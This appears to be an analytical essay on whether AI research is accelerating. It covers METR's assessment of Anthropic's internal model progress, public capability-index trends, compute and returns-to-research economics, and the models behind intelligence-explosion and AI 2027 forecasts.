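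The slope of the index is how many points the best model gains per year. If the slope doubles, a gain that used to take a year takes six months, but models have not necessarily become twice as useful. The formula assumes that the points are equally spaced. The top of the scale depends on a few hard benchmarks that older models fail almost completely. If the fit overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are, it spreads recent models too far apart, and the line bends upward even if progress has not sped up.

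### The public trend

According to Epoch, the best public score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that growth had been about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The public trend was therefore steady for two years, while coding agents came to write most of the code at some leading companies.

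Comparing pairs of models gives less stable answers. The best score rose by about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 and about 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which looks as if progress sped up by a third. Over the whole period from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 14 points a year. A model that is unusually good for its release date can make earlier progress look fast and later progress look slow.

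The acceleration in 2024 is better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four capability measures and checks which curve best predicts data left out of the fit. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

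The pace of progress on the index nearly doubled in 2024 because researchers had found a better way to train models, at a time when AI did little of the research itself. A second speedup of the same size could have a similar cause, so it would not by itself show that AI was speeding up research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for a second speedup in data that outsiders do not normally see. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff assessed Anthropic's research from the inside, and METR published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

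METR saw internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. It also saw figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents, along with documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, which by agreement excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR could hardly have understood the records without them, but their involvement made the assessment less independent.

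The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic trend line, fitted to eight of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. If METR's baseline was similar, the new rate would be about 26 points a year.

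The confidence interval covers the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines, but not uncertainty about how to do the analysis, such as which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied these choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project share that view, but Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, note some disagreement within the team.

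METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely after the speedup from reasoning models began. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic would be in addition to that earlier speedup.

### Ruling out computing power

The simplest explanation for faster progress would be bigger training runs. Todd considered this explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's trend in spring 2026. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic had made an unusually large jump in training compute, it had brought future progress forward and could not keep up the pace.

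METR is confident that this does not explain the year as a whole. It had Anthropic's figures for training compute across many areas of the company's work, and it concludes that compute had not started to grow faster. Compute was still growing, but the slope from before October 2025 already reflects that growth, so only faster growth could make the line steeper.

If compute growth did not speed up, something else must explain the whole acceleration. Kwa's METR model uses yearly growth of fivefold in algorithmic efficiency and 2.6-fold in computing power. Assume that Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth at those rates, and that AECI rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with compute growth unchanged, algorithmic efficiency would then have to grow about 50-fold per year.

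That is an enormous change, which helps explain why METR thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising. METR expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make one hard to achieve without a remarkable increase in other inputs. The calculation also raises the possibility that AECI points have become easier to gain. A company that gets better at training models on tasks with clear scores could gain points quickly without an equal gain in general efficiency.

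### Why released models show a steadier trend

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's figures for the spring supported that reading. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, putting it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about one point above the line, within the normal error.

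Todd thought the jump might be a fluke, since a single model should barely change an estimate of a trend. He proposed watching whether the model's 80% time horizon reached six hours, which would amount to six months of progress in two months. Naam read METR's chart as showing that it reached only about four hours.

The case for a new trend depends on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic had reported an estimated acceleration of 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding recent internal results raised it to METR's 1.9. The newest models strongly influence the slope because there is only a year of data after October 2025.

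A release delay can hide an acceleration, especially if the delay grows. Suppose a company's best internal model scored 150 in October 2025, after years of gains of 14 points a year, and the internal score then rose 26 points over the next year. In October 2025, the company's public models were two months behind, at about 148. By October 2026 they were six months behind, so the best public model matched the internal one from April, at 163. The public score would have risen about 15 points that year, close to the earlier rate of 14, while the internal score rose 26. Delays of several months have occurred. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published in November.

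Epoch's public trend also follows whichever company is leading. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, as Todd notes, and a company catching up can improve faster than the frontier without speeding it up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison could understate its real progress.

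The first reading can explain much of the apparent acceleration. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 20% higher than its scores suggest, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make almost any return to normal look like a speedup. Only internal scores from the other leading companies could show whether the whole frontier has accelerated, and METR had access to internal scores only at Anthropic.

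### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The rest would come from other sources, such as a change in methods or more staff. The calculation starts from the acceleration alone, since a ratio of 1 would mean no change. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, the extra progress is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72:

pace due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

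With the other causes removed, Anthropic would be moving about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues adopted this reading when they revised their forecasts after the report. The 1.7 from Claude Haiku 5.5 is unrelated, as it was an estimate of the total acceleration from every cause.

Both inputs are uncertain, and the result changes a great deal with them.

| Total pace compared with before | Basis | If AI caused 40% of the speedup | If AI caused 80% |
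|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 3 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The top rows would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The 1.7 is surprising mainly because it combines a high total with a high share for AI.

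The evidence for how much AI has contributed to the speedup is much weaker than the evidence for the speedup itself. Benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up, but not why. METR considers its interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. They are probably also consistent with a much smaller effect, because people's reports of their own productivity are unreliable.

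The two figures also cover different periods. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The 80% therefore describes October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. Multiplying them makes sense only if Anthropic's current pace is close to that average. If progress was slower than average early in the year and faster at the end, AI's effect today could be larger than 1.7.

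The estimate of AI's effect also depends on the baseline. Without AI's contribution of 0.72, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.18 times its earlier pace because of the other causes, and AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as that. But Anthropic's staff were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, so the earlier pace includes some help from AI, and a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. Forecasters who put "1.7 times" into a model need to know which baseline the model uses.

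The labour estimates give a rough check on AI's share of the acceleration. Anthropic's automation levels for August suggested that AI was roughly doubling the work its researchers got done. To make progress 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast, that extra labour would have to turn into better models with very little loss, even though training compute was growing no faster than before. Either AI added much more labour than that, as the staff's polls suggest, or it caused less than 80% of the acceleration.

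### What the public cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report, which was about 100 pages long unredacted. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. This view has some support, because people who had not expected a large acceleration changed their minds after seeing the full evidence. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders should probably give METR's judgement, as that of a well-informed expert, more weight than the public charts alone would justify, but less than they would give an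 independently reproduced result.

METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding depends especially heavily on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR is not confident in the result, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A forecaster can reasonably take the finding as a reason not to assume a slowdown in 2027, but it is much weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

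METR limits its estimate to "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. How far the acceleration extends to vaguer work is less certain. The same difference separated the successful alignment agents from the ones whose NeurIPS results the experts rejected. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at scored tasks but no faster at choosing research questions, AI will be able to do scored work much sooner, but the arrival date of a Superhuman AI Researcher may barely change.

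Some of the errors could instead lead to underestimating the pace of progress. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, and that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Progress may also speed up again if Anthropic automates more of its research, and an average over the past year would miss that.

### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

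Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for the "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. For that threshold, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was more equivocal. It put the speedup at just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers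 from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That seems right, because both descriptions fit an estimate of 1.97, but someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined 1.3. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have passed the early-warning threshold.

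The system cards that followed continued this trend. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, and found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it reported a speedup of about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 came within weeks. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore mostly reflects additional data, not a further speedup within those weeks.

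Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on whether all acceleration counts or only the part caused by AI. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. METR's central estimates are that the total pace is close to double the earlier pace, but only 1.7 times that pace when counting AI's part alone. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the total has to reach 2.25 times the earlier pace before AI's part alone amounts to a doubling. That figure is well inside METR's confidence interval, so the data don't rule out either answer.

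Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, replied on the day METR published, writing that many of its conclusions matched his own. In the full post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second concern complicates critics' calls for more public disclosure. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let some outsiders examine the evidence without publishing it.

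McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy. It would be most useful for that analysis to explain how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from everything else. Under METR's main estimate of the total, raising AI's share from 40% to 80% increases AI's effect from about 1.4 to 1.7, and the only public figure for that share is METR's guess.

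## How faster research work turns into faster AI progress

METR estimates that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, while staff report being 12 times as productive. These could both be right, because a company with ten times as much research labour does not progress ten times as fast. Steps that AI hasn't sped up delay some of the extra work, a shortage of chips for experiments limits some of it, and new ideas keep getting harder to find. But each better model also adds labour for building the next one. The balance between these effects determines how long a company takes to get from partial to full automation.

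### Steps that AI does not speed up

Let *p* be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long the work used to take, and let *s* be how many times as fast that share now goes. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a project needs 100 hours and AI does 90 of them ten times as fast, those 90 hours shrink to nine and the other ten stay the same. The project then takes 19 hours, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other ten hours would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 10. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The formula 1/(1 − *f*) in Kwa's METR model, where *f* is the share of the work AI does, is the case in which AI does that share instantly.

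Some slow steps involve no human work. Chan and colleagues point out that a large training run can take three months or more. Suppose a new model takes six months, half for research and half for the training run. Making the research ten times as fast then makes the whole cycle only 1.8 times as fast. A company can partly offset this delay by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that earlier work neglected the time each cycle of AI improvement takes, and that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

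Amdahl's law also assumes that nobody can work around a missing skill. But a team whose AI is poor at picking ideas might test twenty of them and keep the best. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with an elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he sets at 0.61. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, his formula allows unlimited AI labour to raise research output about 370-fold, compared with tenfold under Amdahl's law. The difference is due entirely to how well researchers can compensate for the tasks that AI can't do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on how strongly such tasks would hold back progress.

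### Experiments need computing power

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The simplest way to include them is a production function, which gives research output from the quantities of labour and compute:

research output = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters relative to compute. If *a* is 0.5 and the supply of chips is fixed, ten times the labour gives √10, or about 3.2, times the output. To make research 1.7 times as fast, a company needs 1.7², or about 2.9, times the labour.

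Nobody knows *a* well. Kwa's METR model uses a range of 0.12 to 0.35, which he describes as an educated guess. If *a* were 0.21, a labour uplift of 12 would make research 1.7 times as fast, and the polls of Anthropic's staff would be consistent with METR's estimate. This match is weak support for the polls, because almost any uplift can be made to fit the estimate if *a* can be chosen freely.

Reaching METR's 1.7 probably takes more than 2.9 times the labour, even if *a* is 0.5, because the 1.7 applies to the improvement of whole models. Part of that improvement comes from larger training runs, which AI did not speed up, so research has to speed up by more than 1.7 times. With the growth rates in Kwa's model, fivefold a year from algorithms and 2.6-fold from chips, research would have to go about 2.1 times as fast. If *a* is 0.5, that takes about 4.5 times the labour.

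In this production function, enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips, which is a generous assumption. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, adding labour eventually stops helping. The table shows the effect of a company adding labour but no chips, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | Labour needed for 1.7 times the output |
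|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (labour replaces compute easily) | 4.6 times | No limit | 2.5 times |
| 1 (the formula above) | 3.2 times | No limit | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No gain | No gain | Impossible |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, they were able to replace researchers with compute. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, shown in the top row of the table.

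Whitfill and Wu then replaced each company's raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because an idea meant for a huge model may need a huge experiment. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the bottom row of the table). The same 27 observations therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

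The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on either estimate, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

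Researchers already use much smaller models to predict how a large model will behave, which is some reason to doubt the bottom row. Nobody knows how far those predictions can be trusted at ever larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

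### Ideas get harder to find

A company can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli's examples include removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Both brought large gains, but later improvements of the same size usually take more work.

Economists summarise this with a number, *r*, the returns to research. It measures how strongly research input raises efficiency, relative to how fast new ideas get harder to find. If a company doubles all the research it has ever done, its algorithms double in efficiency *r* times. In the usual notation, efficiency *A* grows according to:

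rate of change of *A* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *R* is research output, *λ* measures how much of it remains after accounting for duplicated effort, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is the ratio *λ*/*β*.

Now suppose AI does all the research labour and the number of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the labour multiplies research output by 2^*a*. Because ideas have become harder to find, the company needs 2^(1/*r*) times the research output just to keep its old pace. Progress therefore speeds up only if *a* is greater than 1/*r*, or:

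*a* × *r* > 1

With *a* at 0.5, *r* has to be above 2 for progress to keep speeding up. Suppose *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The extra AI researchers raise output by 41%, but keeping the same pace would take 59% more. If no effort is duplicated, the next doublings take 6.7, 7.6 and 8.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If *r* is 3, keeping the same pace takes only 26% more output, so the next doublings take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, and progress speeds up without any new chips or human researchers.

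If labour and compute are poor substitutes, the condition is much harder to meet. Extra labour then helps only up to a limit, beyond which progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

The most widely used estimates of *r* come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues rely on. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI, but the 90% intervals for two of the subfields extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill's *r* is meant to be the return to labour alone, with compute held constant. It therefore takes the place of *a* × *r*, and forecasters should compare it directly with 1.

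Chan and colleagues use the subfield averages to calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that neither compute nor data limits progress. The first assumption must eventually fail, because algorithms cannot become infinitely efficient. The numbers of researchers and chips also grew together in the historical data, so the estimates may attribute progress to labour that depended on chips. If labour produced only half the progress attributed to it, the average *r* of about 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.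 Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and list others that would make *r* too low, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's main training.

Some discoveries also help only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that a company might therefore struggle to make fast progress in software if its training compute did not grow. Even with many AI researchers, it could end up with methods it lacked the compute to use. But researchers may have found so many methods that need large training runs because companies kept scaling up, and a company short of chips would look for different ones.

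### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

A company could automate all of its AI research without causing an intelligence explosion, because *a* × *r* could still be below 1. Yet all but two of the 25 researchers in Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) talked about an explosion as if it would follow naturally from automation. METR's 1.7 doesn't show whether one would follow, because it describes how much faster progress has become, and a self-sustaining loop requires each gain to produce enough extra research for a larger gain.

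Cunningham and colleagues try to measure that directly. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year, which implies a return to research of 1. They also estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's Epoch Capabilities Index score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also raise research output about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

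Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If uplift has since risen to 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, each point has raised it by about 9%. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

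An estimate of 9% per point is probably too high for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think that staff exaggerated their uplift, and a fourfold gain in labour produces less than a fourfold gain in research output. If *a* is 0.5, output only doubled, which is a little over 4% per point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point rose recently. If uplift took 11 points to go from 1 to 2 and only the last five to go from 2 to 4, each of those five points raised labour by 15%.

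The threshold is no more certain. It is based on a 2024 study's estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of ten times. If we use the newer estimate and change nothing else, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported 9% would then be enough, but 4% would still be too low. Research input may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

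Evidence about AI's research ability is mixed. Its research taste seems to be improving: in Anthropic's tests in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But when METR paid for increasing amounts of agent work on NanoGPT, the agents found cheap improvements early and almost none after the first few thousand dollars of each run. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. If most AI agents run out of ideas this quickly, running more copies will do little to speed up AI progress.

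If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research, an extra point on a benchmark index may also add less research than Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires.

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of improvement that a single *r* combines. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, and greater capability lets each copy do more kinds of task. A company needs both, because even a million copies will have to wait for people if they can't judge results themselves, and a model that can do everything but needs a lot of computing power will have too few copies to speed up research much.

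Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both have to exceed 1, which they did in 49% of his simulations. The speed of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

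Tadepalli's model covers only whether AI can replace human thinking, so the 49% doesn't account for the chips needed for experiments and training. It is therefore closer to the chance of an explosion if there are enough chips. The overall chance should be lower, and how much lower depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not estimate precisely.

Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, predicts superintelligence in about a year, and therefore a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if software progress alone can sustain the loop. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that this condition is about as likely to hold as not, even before counting the chips needed for experiments, so forecasters can't treat 2027 as the model's unconditional prediction. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson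 and Thomas Houlden called an earlier model a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserved little faith.

Chan and colleagues conclude from this evidence that governments should prepare now for a possible explosion. The group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI's productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They argue that preparing is justified even if the explosion is unlikely, because it would be very harmful if it went badly.

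Agreement among these papers is less informative than it seems, because the same few people produced much of the evidence. Whitfill worked on the main estimates of *r*, on the elasticity study, and on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and Davidson is one of the 22 authors.

The loop could also pass its threshold for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model development much more than others. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. Progress would come in spurts, each ending when AI had used up the easy gains in one area and another area had become the constraint. A forecaster who saw only the first months of a spurt could easily mistake it for an explosion.

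### From partial to full automation

The loop belongs in a timeline because AI starts to speed up research long before it can do all the work. Suppose a company is three years of progress away from full automation, measured at its pace before AI helped. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 and the effect never grows, the company needs 21 months. If the pace keeps rising as the models improve, it needs less time. The table assumes that the pace rises evenly with progress and that *a* is 0.5. Its last column gives the share of research labour that AI would have to do almost instantly by the end.

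| Pace compared with no AI | Time to full automation | Labour uplift needed by the end | Share of labour automated by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 36 months | 1 | None |
| 1.7 throughout | 21 months | 2.9 | 65% |
| 1.7 rising to 3 | 16 months | 9 | 89% |
| 1.7 rising to 5 | 12 months | 25 | 96% |
| 1.7 rising to 10 | 8 months | 100 | 99% |

Most of the time saved comes from early speedups. Going from no help to a steady pace of 1.7 saves 15 months, while a final pace of 10 instead of 5 saves only four, because the company reaches the highest speeds when it is already close to full automation. Forecasters who disagree about how much progress will accelerate in the last stage can therefore give similar dates for full automation, but their disagreement has much more effect on their forecasts of what happens afterwards.

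If labour is a poor substitute for compute, with an elasticity of 0.5, the pace cannot exceed 2 while the supply of chips limits experiments. The company then needs about 20 months, however good its AI researchers become. New chips would raise the maximum pace.

None of the rows requires *a* × *r* to be above 1, because that condition applies to a company with a fixed number of chips. A real company keeps buying chips and hiring people, which helps offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Kwa's METR model, for example, software efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially, so there is no explosion, yet research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations.

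According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an older model of Davidson's estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do 100%. Those jobs cover much more than AI research, so a shorter transition within AI research would be consistent with that estimate.

Lifland and colleagues base a forecast on the strengthening of the loop. They argue that each additional point on the capabilities index has recently multiplied uplift by a larger factor than the one before. Extending that rise in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate. If AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago, and the whole speed-up is therefore recent, the date moves to July 2027. A lower estimate of past uplift brings the forecast forward because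 the same speed-up then happened in less time, whereas a lower estimate of current uplift pushed the date back when using the surveys discussed earlier.

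## Models that combine the trends into a date

Anyone who extends one of these trends has to guess how the others will behave. Time horizons depend on how fast algorithms improve, which depends on how much research AI does, which depends in turn on time horizons. A simulation computes them together in small time steps. Forecasters give each uncertain input a range instead of a single value, then run the simulation thousands of times, drawing new values from the ranges each time. The spread of dates across the runs is the forecast.

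### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario: coding agents substantially speed up AI R&D in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. A superhuman coder triggers the later advances in the scenario, and Lifland and Jurkovic built two models to forecast when it would arrive.

Their time-horizon model starts in March 2025, when the best model had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and uses a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Each run randomly samples a doubling time, a required horizon and a shape for the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% longer. The model then adds time for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and shortens the timeline to account for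 AI's help with research. The median was 2027 for both forecasters.

Their other model adds up the gaps between an AI that saturates RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. A curve fitted to past scores put saturation in 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a third set of estimates for the gaps. The table shows the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
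|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are rough, because medians of skewed ranges don't add up exactly, but they show where the forecasters disagreed. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data for the top two rows and estimated the others much less rigorously. FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and 31 of those months come from the rows with little data. This model gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch, so the five-year spread mostly reflects different guesses about what benchmarks leave out.

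The code also miscalculated how AI's speedup of research grows on the way to the superhuman coder. For a speedup that starts at 1.1 times and ends at 8.5 times, the forecasters intended 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. This made the median about nine months earlier. Lifland had already changed his two models' medians to 2029 and 2030 in May 2025, after feedback on other points, and he disclosed the mistake in December.

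### The dispute over the curve

Critics of the forecast focused on the runs in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon in those runs becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, so they reach any horizon the forecaster requires by then.

The starting point also makes little difference if each doubling takes less time than the last. From a horizon of 15 minutes, a model needs about 16 doublings to reach ten working years, Lifland's median requirement. That takes 73 months if the doubling time is constant and 37 if it shrinks. If the best model of March 2025 had only been able to do tasks of 15 seconds, it would take 100 months with a constant doubling time and 41 with a shrinking one. So in the almost half of Lifland's runs where the doubling time shrank, the date barely depended on how capable models actually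 were, which was the input METR had measured best.

Lifland and Jurkovic had based their assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last partly on the faster growth of horizons since 2024, and partly on the usual argument that longer tasks require few new skills. After the criticism, they published an analysis of how much the assumption matters. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and argued that any such forecast must, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. This is a fair defence of making the forecast, but in offering it they conceded most of the critics' point about how to read it.

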